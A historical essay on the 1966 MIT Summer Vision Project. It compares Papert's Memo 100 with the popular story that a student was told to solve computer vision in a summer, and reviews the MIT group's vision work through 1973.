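# The 1966 MIT Summer Vision Project and the story that vision would be solved in a summer

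## What the 1966 memo proposed

The Summer Vision Project was an attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build part of a computer vision system in the summer of 1966. Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to extract information about objects and scenes from images. Most people who know of the project know it through a story that Marvin Minsky or Seymour Papert, two founders of AI research at MIT, expected one or a few students to solve computer vision in a summer. *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023), a short blog post, describes Papert as "planning to solve most open problems in computer vision" that summer.

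In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) set out goals, a schedule and a list of who would do what. The memo, dated July 7, 1966, is number 100 in the Vision Memo series of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Group and is called "Memo 100" below.

### The laboratory and the state of machine vision

The Artificial Intelligence Group belonged to Project MAC, a computing laboratory that MIT organised in the spring of 1963 with money from the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The laboratory's main purpose was to let many people use a computer interactively at the same time, and most of its work had nothing to do with vision. Its members came from fourteen academic departments.

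The group had its own computer for vision work, a PDP-6 made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. According to the Project MAC progress report for July 1965 to July 1966, its core memory held 16,000 words, and one programmer had suspended work on a music system because the existing parts already filled the machine. A memory of 262,144 words was due that summer. The group also had two electronic cameras. One was a vidicon, a standard type of television camera. The other was an image dissector, which a computer can direct to measure the light at chosen points of a scene. Papert's word "vidisector" almost certainly means the image dissector.

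These devices served a larger project under Minsky, who wanted a computer to find, grasp and assemble the parts of a simple mechanical device. By mid-1966 the group had made a mechanical arm catch a thrown ball and pick up a cube from a table. Neither task needed much vision. The ball was a small, bright target against its surroundings, and no program had to analyse its shape. In the same Project MAC report, Minsky argued that many earlier "pattern-recognition" schemes had failed because each tested one special technique in isolation on a problem that needed a large system. This helps explain why Papert, at most a few weeks later, wanted many small programs to work together.

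The main precedent was Lawrence Roberts's doctoral thesis in MIT's electrical engineering department, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (1963). *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems* (Mackworth, 1976) describes the version that Roberts published in 1965, which used two programs. The first turned a photograph into a line drawing. The second interpreted the drawing as an arrangement of three kinds of solid: a cube, a rectangular wedge and a hexagonal prism. It could stretch, turn and shift these models, and join them face to face to make compound objects.

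The program interpreted a drawing by fitting models to it. If *R* is the unknown stretching, turning and shifting that makes a model match the real object, and *P* is the camera's known perspective projection, then the picture shows the model under the combined transformation *H* = *RP*. The program used the arrangement of lines and corners in the drawing to choose a candidate model, and paired at least four points on the model with points in the picture. From those pairs it calculated *H*, and then *R* = *HP*<sup>−1</sup>, which gave the object's identity and its position except for its distance from the camera. To get the distance, the program assumed that the object's underside rested on the ground. If the fit was bad, it tried another model. Otherwise, it deleted the lines that the model accounted for and began again on the rest.

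A computer could already locate simple flat-sided solids in a photograph, but Roberts's three models included nothing round, and his method depended on first getting a usable line drawing. Adolfo Guzman, a research assistant in the group, had a newer program called POLYBRICK that could pick out box-shaped solids even where one partly hid another. It worked from an idealised drawing rather than a camera image. The drawing was already coded as a list of corners and the connections between them, with no noise or perspective distortion.

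### Goals for July and August

Papert opened Memo 100 by describing the project as an attempt "to use our summer workers effectively" in building "a significant part of a visual system". He had chosen the task partly because it split into sub-problems that people could work on independently. He hoped the combined system would be complex enough to be "a real landmark" in pattern recognition. Gerald Sussman, a Project MAC undergraduate, would coordinate the meetings. Papert had set the basic structure only for the first phase, which would last until sometime in July, and he invited everyone to help decide on the second.

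The memo set three general goals. The primary one was to divide a vidisector picture into likely objects, likely background areas and "chaos", meaning whatever the programs could not yet assign to either. Papert called this figure-ground analysis. The second goal was to describe the picture's regions, which are connected patches with roughly constant properties such as colour or texture. Papert thought these two goals were inseparable in practice, because a program can hardly decide which patches belong to an object without analysing their shapes and surfaces. The final goal was object identification, which meant naming objects by matching them against "a vocabulary of known objects". This was narrower than seeing in general, since the system could name only things that someone had described to it beforehand.

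The specific goals were even narrower. Papert wanted the group to get a simple version running as soon as possible and then elaborate it. For July, the scenes would contain only balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap. Each face would have its own uniform colour or texture, though the faces of a brick could match, and the background would be uniform. These restrictions remove much of what makes vision hard. Without overlaps, the program does not have to infer the shape of a partly hidden object, and with uniform faces, a change in colour or texture usually marks a real boundary.

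In August the group would relax these restrictions in two steps. The first priority was the same kinds of shape with complicated surfaces and backgrounds. Papert's examples were a cigarette pack with writing and coloured bands on it, and a cylindrical battery. On the pack, a change of colour no longer shows where a face ends, because the lettering also produces colour changes. After that the group would extend the class of objects to "tools, cups, etc."

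The schedule was tight, with a little over three weeks from the memo's date to meet the July goal. The step from the July goal to the August goal was also much larger than the short list suggests, because a cup has a handle and a hollow interior, and a tool can have almost any outline.

### Who had which part

Papert divided the system into ten lettered parts and put names against each.

| Part | Task | People |
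|---|---|---|
| (a) | Measure surface properties, such as colour and texture | Speciner, with Gosper |
| (b) | Select the measurements that suit the scene | Simpson |
| (c) | Propose connected regions with "constant" surface properties | Sussman |
| (d) | Keep track of the regions found and the areas examined, and call (c) until satisfied | Lamport |
| (e) | Keep a list of properties for each region | Sussman and Lamport |
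| (f) | Trace each region's outer boundary | Sussman, consulting Greenblatt and Gosper |
| (g) | Find properties of the boundary curve, such as straightness or convexity | White, Geffner and Simpson |
| (h) | Divide the curve into segments and describe them | White, Geffner and Simpson |
| (i) | Analyse shading, highlights and texture across a whole surface | Benjamin and Speciner |
| (j) | Identify objects and direct the system at the highest level | Henneman, Guzman and Sussman |

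That makes eleven people, two of whom (Gosper and Greenblatt) appear only as advisers or collaborators on someone else's part. Sussman had a share in four parts, including the first step in finding regions and the last step in naming objects.

The Project MAC personnel lists class Sussman as an undergraduate, Guzman and Geffner as research assistants, and Lamport, Henneman and Gosper as research staff. Speciner, Simpson, White and Benjamin are missing from the Artificial Intelligence Group's list for that year, possibly because they joined only for the summer. Speciner and White seem to have stayed or come back, since *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) lists an M. Speciner and a J. L. White among the group's members. Leslie Lamport, later well known for work on distributed computing, recalled writing Lisp programs for a vision project that summer. This recollection appears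 in a brief note beside the record of *Summer Vision Programs*, a memorandum from the same project that Lamport did not remember.

Later parts of the project would read the property list in part (e) and add to it. For each region, the list would record the surface quality, the size, the length of the boundary and the points along it, an x-y rectangle (presumably the smallest upright box around the region), the moments (numbers that summarise how an area is distributed) and the neighbouring regions. Sharing this list made it practical to give the parts to different people. White, Geffner and Simpson, for instance, needed only a list of boundary points to begin work, and they could have written one by hand before Sussman's boundary tracer ran.

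The one feature Papert picked out as original was that the system would start from surfaces "rather than lines or contours". Roberts's early method, as Minsky and Papert later described it, had started instead with places where brightness changed sharply and assembled the strongest of them into edges. The program proposed in Memo 100 would find regions first and then take their outlines as the boundaries.

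### The PATTERN-ACTION rules

For the top level of the system, Papert wanted "maximal flexibility" in adding heuristic rules, which usually help but are not guaranteed to. At the time, he proposed a list of rules in the form PATTERN-ACTION. The system would compare each rule's pattern with a region's property list. The action would then modify that list, although Papert expected that it would usually change nothing.

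An action could be as simple as a true-or-false rule. A region with four straight sides, for example, might be labeled a "possible brick face". An action could also be a complicated program that called on any other function in the system, so a guess about an object might send the program back to examine the picture again. Papert intended to write these larger actions in CONVERT, a programming language that Guzman had helped develop. A CONVERT program compares an expression with a series of patterns until one fits, then builds a new expression from the template paired with that pattern. The language already ran on the group's PDP-6.

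The scheme is attractive because people can extend it piecemeal. To have the system recognize cups, someone would add a description of a cup to the list, and the region finder could in principle stay the same. It is less clear that a description short enough to write down would pick out real cups under real lighting, and the memo includes no test of this.

### From light readings to the word "cylinder"

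The memo describes only one object in detail, a cylinder, but that description is enough to follow a July scene through the whole system. Suppose a plain cylinder with a red side and a yellow top stands upright on a table, and the camera looks down on it at an angle.

The vidisector measures the light at each point through colour filters, giving three intensities. A curved surface is brighter where it faces the lamp, so the raw readings vary across it. For example, the readings might be 60, 30 and 20 in the bright part and 30, 15 and 10 in the shade. Each reading is halved in the shade, but the ratio of the first to the second is 2 in both places. Such ratios are among the colour functions that Papert assigned to Speciner in part (a), and Simpson's programs in part (b) were to detect that they suit a scene like this better than raw brightness does.

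Sussman's region finder groups neighbouring points with nearly the same ratio. It proposes one region for the side and another for the top, surrounded by background. Lamport's program tracks which areas of the picture remain unexamined and keeps calling the region finder until it has covered enough of the picture. Each region gets a property list, and the lists for the side and the top record that the two regions touch.

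Next, the boundary program scans the rectangle around each region more finely and produces an ordered list of points along the outline. The curve programs turn those points into a description, which Papert gave for both visible faces. Face 1 is "convex, smooth", which fits the top of the cylinder, since a circle seen at an angle appears as an ellipse. Face 2, the side, has four segments: a line, a smooth convex curve, another line and a smooth concave curve. The two lines are parallel to each other, and so are the two curves. The lines are the left and right edges, the convex curve is the lower edge, and the concave curve is the upper edge, where the front of the top face cuts into the side.

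These descriptions go into the property lists, and the system compares them with its stored models. The model of a cylinder, for example, is a pattern in the same form as the descriptions, so the system identifies an object as a cylinder when its description matches that pattern.

The matching step is less clear than the others. Papert wrote of matching a pattern against the property list of *a region*, but a cylinder seen from above occupies two regions. The description of the top face alone does not identify a cylinder, because a ball also has a smooth, convex outline. To tell a ball from the lid of a cylinder, the system would have to use either the record of neighbouring regions or the shading analysis in part (i). The plan included both, but Papert did not explain how the rules would combine them. He left that work to Henneman, Guzman and Sussman under part (j), the only one of the ten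 parts for which he gave a title and names but no description of its own.

### What Papert left out

Minsky's name does not appear in Memo 100. Papert wrote of "summer workers" and never called them undergraduates, although Sussman was an undergraduate. He set dates for particular collections of objects but not for a general vision system, and he did not predict that the group would solve vision. The closest he came to an open-ended promise was the "etc." he wrote after tools and cups.

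Two transcriptions of *The Summer Vision Project* on the Daily Papert website agree on all of this. They differ mainly in how they group the surface measurements under part (a). Papert's abstract in MIT's catalogue record states the purpose and the three general goals in almost the same words, so the website is not the only source for the wording of those passages.

Minsky gave a date for a working system in the Project MAC progress report rather than in Memo 100. The group planned programs that would divide a scene into regions and combine the regions into proposed objects, much as in the memo, and Guzman was extending his work on line drawings. Minsky expected the merger of these efforts to produce "a first-generation system for seeing" that would be running that fall. But he called the wider problem of analysing real three-dimensional scenes the most difficult one facing the project, and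 expected it to occupy most of the group's attention "for an indefinite period".

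## How the popular story differs from the memo

Most versions of the popular story center on Minsky, but his name does not appear in Memo 100. Szeliski (2022) retells the best-known version in *Computer Vision*, a widely used textbook, and calls it a "well-known story". In this version, Minsky asked Sussman to spend the summer of 1966 "linking a camera to a computer" and then to have the computer "describe what it saw".

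### Where the story came from

Szeliski took this wording from page 781 of a 2006 history by Margaret Boden, a historian and philosopher of cognitive science. He adds in a footnote that Boden cited Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI as the original source. Crevier's book, published 27 years after the summer project, is therefore the earliest printed version in this chain of citations. Szeliski does not say who told Crevier the story.

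People were probably telling the story long before 1993. In *The Deep Learning Revolution*, Sejnowski (2018) recalled hearing it as a graduate student, which would have been in the 1970s. In that version, Minsky's laboratory won a defence research grant to build a robot that could play ping-pong. The researchers had forgotten to ask for money for a vision program, so they gave the job to a graduate student as a summer project.

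Sejnowski had always thought this was apocryphal, and the part about forgetting vision is hard to believe because by mid-1966 the group had two electronic cameras and Guzman was already working on programs to interpret drawings of solids. The ping-pong detail may be a distorted memory of the mechanical arm that caught a thrown ball, though that is a guess. A 2018 recollection of 1970s gossip is weak evidence for any detail, but reasonable evidence that the story did not start with Crevier.

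A version without names was published separately. According to the foreword of Richard Hartley and Andrew Zisserman's textbook *Multiple View Geometry in Computer Vision* (2004), leading AI experts of the 1960s thought that making a computer see was about as hard as "a summer student's project". The foreword contains no claim that anyone set such a project. A 2001 review of the textbook already mentions the foreword's point about underestimating vision, so the remark was probably in print before Boden's book.

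The story spread beyond textbooks. Randall Munroe put it in the hidden caption of a web comic, xkcd's *Tasks*, with "a couple of undergrads" in place of Sussman. Around the project's fiftieth anniversary, Sweeney told it with an unspecified number of undergraduates in *50 years of computer vision* (2016), an email to a university laboratory's mailing list. Jayatilaka's blog post is unusual in attributing the plan to Papert, but the plan it describes is the most ambitious of any version.

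| Version | Who set the task | Who received it | The task | What they expected by the end of the summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papert, in Memo 100 | Papert | Eleven named people, with Sussman as coordinator | Divide a picture into regions, describe them and name objects from a known list | Simple solids in July, then harder surfaces, then "tools, cups, etc." |
| Szeliski, after Boden and Crevier | Minsky | Sussman | Link a camera to a computer and have the computer describe what it saw | A summer's work, with no standard of success |
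| Sejnowski, as first heard | Minsky's laboratory | A graduate student | Write the vision program for a ping-pong robot | A finished program, by implication |
| *Multiple View Geometry in Computer Vision* | No one | No one | Make a computer see | Nothing specific |
| xkcd | Minsky | A couple of undergraduates | Program a computer to use a camera to identify objects in a scene | The problem solved |
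| Sweeney | "They" | Undergraduates | Recognise objects in an image | Object recognition solved in a few months |
| Jayatilaka | Papert | No one named | Solve most open problems in computer vision | Most of them solved |

### Comparing the versions with Memo 100

Memo 100 suggests that Papert, not Minsky, set the task. Crediting Minsky is a natural mistake because he was more famous and led the larger robot project that the vision work served. He may also have helped plan the summer. But because Papert wrote the memo, it is not good evidence that Minsky personally miscalculated.

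The claim that the project was given to a single student is further from the record. Papert gave Sussman the most parts but also assigned work to ten other people. Even Szeliski's footnote, which corrects the story by naming Papert as the memo's author, describes the participants as "a whole cohort of students". At least five of the eleven were research assistants or research staff. Some of those missing from Project MAC's personnel lists could have been undergraduates like Sussman, so versions of the story that mention more than one undergraduate may be right about that. They still leave out the more experienced people on the project.

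The versions differ most over the task itself. Papert's program only had to name objects whose descriptions someone had already supplied, and in July those objects could not overlap. The version in Szeliski leaves out these restrictions. It is not absurd as a summary, because a program that took in a July scene and printed "cylinder" and "brick" would, in a limited sense, have described what it saw. But without the restrictions, the project becomes "make a computer see", which is easily exaggerated into Jayatilaka's "most open problems".

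Munroe's caption is closer to Memo 100 than most versions of the story. Identifying objects in a scene was the project's final goal, and Papert wanted the system to reach some everyday objects in August. But the caption ends by saying that half a century later "we're still working on it". Researchers were still working on the general problem of recognising any object in any scene, while Papert's schedule was for a small collection of objects and, at first, a plain background. The joke depends on treating these as one problem, and so does Sweeney's email, which contrasts a few months of undergraduate work with fifty years and billions of dollars.

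The memo's schedule was still unrealistic. Papert hoped to get from plain bricks to cups and tools in under two months.

### The camera and the quotation

The sentence about linking a camera to a computer does not appear in Memo 100, and the memo does not ask anyone to connect a camera. Szeliski put the sentence in quotation marks because the words are Boden's, but a hurried reader could easily take them for Minsky's instructions. The online encyclopedia article on Sussman cites Memo 100 as the source of the quotation. The same article cites a 2018 piece by the roboticist Danica Kragic in the journal *Science Robotics* for the claim that the story is a common one.

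Others have used Memo 100 similarly. Sejnowski told the audience that the MIT archives support the story, and he read out Papert's opening sentence, which mentions "summer workers" and part of a visual system. Sweeney linked to a scan of the memo. The memo confirms that there was a summer project on vision, which seems to have made details it does not contain more believable.

The camera detail is also doubtful because the group had already connected one. Minsky (1965), in *Television Camera-To-Computer Adapter*, announced a "just completed" device that could attach any standard closed-circuit television camera to the PDP-6 through a single connector. A simple program could then load a digitised image into the computer's memory, at whatever size and position the programmer chose. The computer's interrupt system kept reading the image in automatically, so the programmer did not have to manage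 the transfer. Minsky invited people to discuss uses for the device, and was most interested in a machine for reading printed pages and recognition programs to work with the mechanical hand.

MIT's catalogue dates this memo January 1, 1965. The day is probably a placeholder, since the catalogue also gives July 1, 1966 for the memo that Papert dated July 7. The adapter was about eighteen months old when the summer project began if the month is right, and at least six months old if only the year is right.

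Minsky's ideas had also reached Stanford by June 1965. *A Television Camera Interface for the PDP-1*, a memorandum written there that month, described several ways to connect a television camera to an older computer and credited the major concepts to Minsky. Three of the methods could read only a 36-bit portion of any horizontal line in the picture, whereas the MIT adapter delivered a whole image to memory.

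The adapter memo does not prove that every camera in the laboratory was working in July 1966, because the adapter was for standard television cameras and the summer project was to use a different device, the vidisector. But none of the ten parts of Papert's plan involved camera hardware, and in the first part he assumed that the vidisector would supply light intensities. "Linking a camera to a computer" may only ever have been a loose way of saying "writing the software that interprets the picture". That reading would make the sentence defensible, but Papert divided that task among eleven people.

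### Could Minsky have given Sussman a separate assignment?

People who tell the popular story can fairly reply that a memo by Papert cannot show what Minsky said to Sussman. Many of this group's projects in those years left no written record. Minsky could have told Sussman in May or June to get a computer to describe what a camera saw, and Papert could then have turned that casual instruction into an organised plan. Memo 100 would look the same if this had happened. Its August goals are also consistent with someone in the laboratory having been very optimistic.

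In 2006, at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field, Sejnowski asked Minsky whether the popular story was true. By Sejnowski's account, Minsky shook his head and said that people had the facts wrong, because the laboratory had given the job to undergraduates rather than to a graduate student. He apparently did not dispute the rest of the story.

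*50 years of computer vision* (Turk, 2016) gives a quite different answer. Matthew Turk, a computer vision researcher, was replying to Sweeney's email about half an hour after it went out. He wrote that Minsky had told a class that included Turk that the founders "were not so naïve". The project had a specific early goal and was not an attempt at object recognition or computer vision in general. Turk also wrote that Sussman took charge to bring "fresh eyes" to the group and "shake things up a bit".

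Turk's report deserves some weight because Turk heard Minsky in person and the claim about limited aims matches what Papert wrote in 1966. But the report is Turk's memory of Minsky's memory, and Minsky had an obvious reason to tell students that the project had been less foolish than its reputation. The email also does not clearly separate Minsky's remarks from Turk's own reading of Memo 100. For example, the point that Papert promised only "a" significant part of "a" system sounds more like Turk's argument than Minsky's.

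There is less evidence for the "fresh eyes" explanation than for the point about limited aims. Papert's stated reason for the project was that the laboratory wanted to use its summer workers well. Sussman, who was 19, had been involved in AI research at MIT since 1964, so he was not a complete newcomer, although vision may have been new to him.

The two reports differ mostly in tone. Minsky could have given undergraduates a large share of the project and still thought of it as a limited one. The settings may explain the difference, since people are more likely to joke in a quick exchange at an anniversary meeting than when explaining something to a class. Neither report has Minsky saying that the group expected to solve vision by September. Minsky's own writing from 1966 is better evidence of what he expected than either recollection. At that time, he expected a first working system in the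 fall and an "indefinite period" of work on real scenes.

Sussman could probably settle who asked for what, but no published account by Sussman is easy to find. In the note on *Summer Vision Programs*, Lamport mentions only "a computer vision project", without saying who assigned it or what anyone hoped for.

It seems unlikely that Minsky gave a separate assignment, mainly because he would have been giving one student a job that Papert was dividing among eleven people in the same laboratory that summer. More simply, the story may have grown out of Sussman's role as coordinator. Sussman already had that role when Papert wrote Memo 100, so somebody must have asked him to take it, probably in conversation, and it could easily have been Minsky. A few retellings would be enough to turn "Minsky put an undergraduate in charge of the summer vision project" into "Minsky told an undergraduate to solve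 vision over the summer".

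## Whether the group underestimated the problem: results from 1966 to 1973

Whether the group was overconfident depends on how its expectations compare with what it built, regardless of who gave Sussman the job. Papert set dates for the goals in Memo 100, so part of the comparison is straightforward.

### What the summer produced

The group wrote a fair amount of vision software in 1966. CSAIL's *Artificial Intelligence Laboratory Series Complete Listing*, a catalogue of memos from MIT's AI laboratory, lists seven memos on vision from the rest of that year besides Memo 100. Some match parts of Papert's plan closely. White (1966), in *Figure Boundary Description Routings for the PDP-6sVision Project*, described programs that took the vidisector's output and fitted straight lines or conic curves, such as ellipses, to the boundaries of objects. They produced a list of segments for each boundary,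 which is roughly what Papert wanted from parts (f) to (h). Lamport's 25-page memo, *Summer Vision Programs*, followed in October. Its programs start from a square array of values describing a scene. Lamport later called the memo "of no technical interest" except as an early example of precise documentation.

By August, Richard Greenblatt and J. T. Holloway had a program called SIDES 21 that turned the light intensities in a picture into a graph of the lines that form the sides of a solid or a flat figure. So within weeks of Memo 100, the group was also trying the older approach of starting from lines rather than surfaces.

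None of the abstracts describes a program that met the July goal of naming the balls, bricks and cylinders in a picture. The memo most likely to describe one is *Summer Vision Group: A Quick Look at Some of Our Programs*, by Sussman and Guzman. The catalogue has no abstract for it, and its date, July 1966, is early for a finished system.

Work from the following winter suggests that the parts of the system had not yet been joined. In January 1967 Guzman described a program that compared a scene with stored models and identified the objects that matched, much as part (j) required. It could handle curved objects, whatever their size or position. But someone had to enter the scene as noise-free symbols, and the program could recognise only unobstructed objects. In February Minsky proposed a set of basic programs for handling arrays of picture data and told colleagues that "we should start on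 it at once". By April Griffith had a program, described in *POLYSEG* (1967), that turned a list of boundary points into the corners of a polygon, a problem similar to the one White had worked on in September.

The group therefore probably missed its July goal, and there is no sign that it reached its August goal. Minsky's forecast of a first working system by that fall was probably wrong too.

However, Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, an application to the defence agency that funded them, dated the group's first "visually-controlled tower-building programs" to 1965–1966. They wrote that these programs saw real blocks, as long as the blocks were well lit and did not hide one another. If the date is right, Papert's July goal was already within reach for bricks, though not for balls or cylinders. But the date comes from a brief history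 in a funding request written seven years later. The 1966 Project MAC report describes the arm picking up a single cube with little help from vision, so the date may refer to the start of the work or to a simpler system than the one the group showed in 1968.

### The block-stacking system of 1968

The group demonstrated that system at MIT in the spring. According to Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (1968), it combined a computer, image-dissector cameras and a mechanical arm. It could recognise blocks of various sizes and shapes, locate them on a table, and stack them without step-by-step instructions. An operator could ask for the tallest possible tower or separate stacks sorted by size.

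For blocks, this covers most of what Papert had wanted by the end of July 1966, and adds the arm. It came about 21 months after that deadline.

In the same article, Minsky wrote, "We do not like to predict how far artificial intelligence can be carried". People who defend the group can reasonably quote this as caution, but the rest of the sentence limits it to the ideas and programming techniques of the time. He added that a simple new idea sometimes removes a problem that had seemed insurmountable, which is a fairly optimistic view of research.

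Minsky and Papert still predicted specific results. In their report for July 1967 to June 1968, they expected that some time in 1969 they would show the computer a structure of children's blocks and have it build a working copy. In their next report, which covers some work up to February 1970, they described a program that plans the order in which to build such a structure, but did not mention the copying demonstration.

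### How SEE separated objects

Meanwhile, Guzman had made progress on objects that partly hide one another. The group's earlier methods needed a model of each kind of object, as did Roberts's program and the approach proposed in Memo 100. Guzman's new program, SEE, used more general knowledge of how solid bodies appear in drawings. It grouped the regions of a line drawing into bodies but did not identify the bodies.

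SEE worked mainly from the junctions where lines meet. Three faces meet at a Y-shaped junction, which SEE used as evidence that they belong to the same body, so it linked each pair. At an arrow-shaped junction, it linked only the two faces on either side of the shaft. A T-shaped junction usually appears where one object partly hides another, so SEE added no links there.

A cube seen from above one corner has three visible faces. The near corner is a Y, which links all three pairs of faces. Each of the three edges from that corner ends in an arrow, which links the two faces beside that edge a second time. Every pair of visible faces therefore has two links.

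If two cubes touch, the junction where their corners merge can create a false link between them. SEE first groups faces joined by two or more links into "nuclei", then decides which nucleus each more weakly linked face belongs to. A single false link is therefore not enough to join two cubes whose own faces are doubly linked. Guzman added other kinds of evidence for harder scenes, such as T-junctions that line up on either side of an object in front.

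With SEE, the group could deal with overlapping objects, which Papert had excluded in July 1966, but the program needed a good line drawing. Minsky and Papert acknowledged a year later that they had reported the work in an odd order, since getting a clean drawing from the real world is "logically prior" to interpreting one. They explained that the interpretation work had depended less on solving hardware and systems problems first. This is believable, because their first television camera had given noisy images and they had to help design its replacement. But the light itself turned out to be a harder problem than the equipment.

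### Three white cubes

The main example in the group's 1968–1969 report was a seemingly easy scene of three dull white cubes against a dark background, with one cube above the other two. A lamp lit them from above and to the right of the camera. Arnold Griffith, a member of the group, measured the light along horizontal scans of 1,000 points each.

The raw measurements were hard to make out. Griffith's method brought out the edges by calculating the second derivative, which is the rate at which the slope of the brightness changes, and averaging it over neighbouring points. If the readings along part of a scan are 10, 10, 10, 40, 40, 40, the differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 30, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 30, −30, 0. A sharp edge therefore appears as a pulse in one direction followed by a pulse in the other. Steady shading, such as 10, 12, 14, 16, gives only zeros.

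The outer edges of the cubes produced this double pulse. The front edge of the lower right cube instead appeared as a thin highlight, with a more symmetrical signal. The top of that cube reflected the bright cube above it, because even dull paint reflects more strongly at a low angle. The plots also showed a crack between the two lower cubes, a spot of dirt on a corner, and two shadow boundaries, one of them blurred.

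The real edges between two white faces, however, often gave only small signals, and a coarse scan could easily miss their narrow highlights. A program with a low signal threshold will pick up dirt and reflections, but raising the threshold will make it lose edges inside the cubes, and there may be no single threshold that avoids both mistakes.

The surface-based method in Memo 100 would also have had trouble with this scene, although Minsky and Papert did not say so. The colour ratios are nearly the same across three white cubes, so a region finder that relied on them could merge the whole pile into one region. Papert had already allowed for bricks with matching faces in July.

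### Horizontal and vertical systems

Minsky and Papert thought that most earlier attempts at analysing scenes had failed because they followed the same plan. The program put the picture through a fixed series of stages:

1. Remove noise, for example by smoothing.
2. Enhance features such as changes in brightness.
3. Extract features such as edges and corners.
4. Group the features into objects.
5. Identify the objects.

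They called this a horizontal system. Its weakness is that mistakes at one stage carry over into the later stages. If each of the five stages were right 90 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would be right only 59 percent of the time.

One mistake can also cause others. On the white cubes, smoothing in stage 1 might remove a thin highlight. Stage 3 would then find no edge there, and in stage 4 SEE, working from a drawing without that edge, might merge two bodies or split one.

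Improving each stage separately would help, but Minsky and Papert did not think it would be enough, because early decisions often depend on information that only later stages have. Deciding whether a faint line is an edge can require knowing where the lamp is and which objects are likely to be present. Their extreme example was a program analysing a room without knowing what a picture frame means. Such a program would presumably treat the objects in a painting as part of the room.

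They proposed a vertical system instead, in which the program can guess about an object and then go back to the picture for more evidence. For example, edges are often missing where the outline in a drawing of a pile of blocks has an inward corner, so the program proposes a line from that corner into the interior. The line might lead to another corner, continue an edge the program has already found, or run vertically. The program then looks for an edge only along that line.

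Testing only proposed lines takes much less computation than searching the whole picture, and is also more reliable. Minsky and Papert expected the program to propose tens of lines rather than thousands. If a detector gave a false alarm once in every 1,000 tests, it would report about ten nonexistent edges in 10,000 blind tests, but usually none in 20 tests of proposed lines. The program could therefore make the detector more sensitive and catch fainter edges. Griffith already had a complete system of this kind working. For structures made only of rectangular blocks, Manuel Blum had shown that a program could reconstruct many of the interior edges from the outline alone.

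Minsky and Papert did not apply this diagnosis to Memo 100, so the comparison is an inference from the two documents. Papert's ten parts look mostly horizontal, with surface measurements at one end and object models at the other. Dividing the work among eleven people encouraged this structure, since people can work independently most easily when each program has a fixed input and output.

But the plan was also partly vertical, since the PATTERN-ACTION rules could send the program back to the picture. Papert also listed highlight detection among the surface properties to measure, but he gave no rule for using a highlight, or anything else, to correct a bad boundary. He seems to have seen that the system would need feedback but underestimated how much even plain blocks would require.

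### What worked by 1970

By early 1970 the group had a complete, horizontal chain of programs. Thomas Binford's program TOPOLOGIST extracted lines from the picture, and a program by Hosakere Mahabala determined which lines met and where. SEE grouped the resulting regions into bodies. A program by Patrick Winston then recognised wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks.

Winston's program could also learn arrangements of blocks from examples, which went beyond anything in Memo 100. To teach it what an arch was, someone showed it an arch and then a similar structure in which the two supports touched. The program compared its descriptions of the two and added the requirement that the supports not touch. Another counterexample taught it that the supports had to hold up the top piece, and another arch taught it that this piece didn't have to be a brick.

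The early stages were still weak. Minsky and Papert described the history of edge-finding programs as "long and inconclusive". They listed five attempts at turning a series of boundary points into a well-described curve, including Griffith's POLYSEG and the 1966 line-finder, and judged that none was well enough understood to be theoretically firm. Papert had given essentially the same task to White, Geffner and Simpson for the summer of 1966. Greenblatt was also still working on edges. After a demonstration, Baumgart (1969) called Greenblatt's newer edge finder "plausibly good" in *Notes on a Visit to M.I.T*.

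### What remained in 1973

The 1973 proposal has the strongest evidence that the original schedule was too optimistic. Minsky and Papert wrote that their vision system could so far deal only with solids that had uniform flat faces, such as blocks, wedges and pyramids. Papert had wanted a system to handle balls and cylinders, which were in his first and easiest set of objects, by the end of July 1966. Seven years later, the main system could handle overlapping blocks but still not those round objects.

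Some separate programs had begun to handle curved surfaces. By 1970 Berthold Horn could reconstruct the shape of a sphere from its shading, assuming the sphere was uniformly coloured and lit by a compact source. Lawrence Krakauer was developing a system for scenes such as a bowl of fruit. The group also stayed with simple solids partly by choice. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) named the blocks world, a simplified setting of plain geometric solids, as one of their two main subjects for experiments. They considered it better suited to studying vision, language and common sense than the puzzles and games of earlier AI research.

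In 1973 the group's main goal was a machine that could find and replace a faulty diode on an unfamiliar circuit board after hearing an ordinary English instruction. The machine would have to see components with "curves, highlights, colors, stripes, shadows and so on". Many resistors are small cylinders with coloured bands, so they resemble the battery and the striped cigarette pack that Papert had scheduled for August 1966. Other goals included making a cup of instant coffee, which requires seeing a liquid change shape, and watching a person learn to walk a tightrope.

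### How far the charge holds

The August goals were far too ambitious, and the result is hard to call a near miss. The July goal was more reasonable, at least for bricks, but the group probably missed that too. The way Papert organised the work is easier to defend, because he put the simplest scenes first and left the second phase open to discussion, so the group could discover that blocks were difficult before committing to cups. The later programs for simple solids were also useful research, and the 1968–1969 diagnosis came from trying to make such programs work.

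Minsky's open-ended 1966 forecast for real scenes is stronger evidence that the group did not underestimate the problem than his caution in 1968. The caution came two years after Memo 100, so it may reflect what the group had learned by then rather than what anyone believed in 1966.

If the group learned caution, it did not apply it consistently. In the 1973 proposal, Minsky and Papert declined to give a date for each goal but added that they "would be surprised if any of them took as much as three years", even though they called some of the goals much more difficult than the circuit-board task. They also guessed that intelligence has fewer subsystems than an Apollo mission and that the laboratory had already considered "a significant fraction" of the necessary topics. Funding applications tend to be optimistic, so these statements may overstate their private confidence. But after spending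 seven years finding out how hard it was to make a computer see blocks, they still proposed to deal with liquids, striped components and moving people in less than half that time.

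## What the story can show about Moravec's paradox and AI forecasts

People who retell the popular story usually draw one of two lessons from it. One is that perception is much harder than it feels, which is the core of Moravec's paradox. The other is that AI researchers' forecasts are too optimistic. These lessons are distinct, though easy to confuse, since a person can know that seeing is hard and still expect machines to do it soon.

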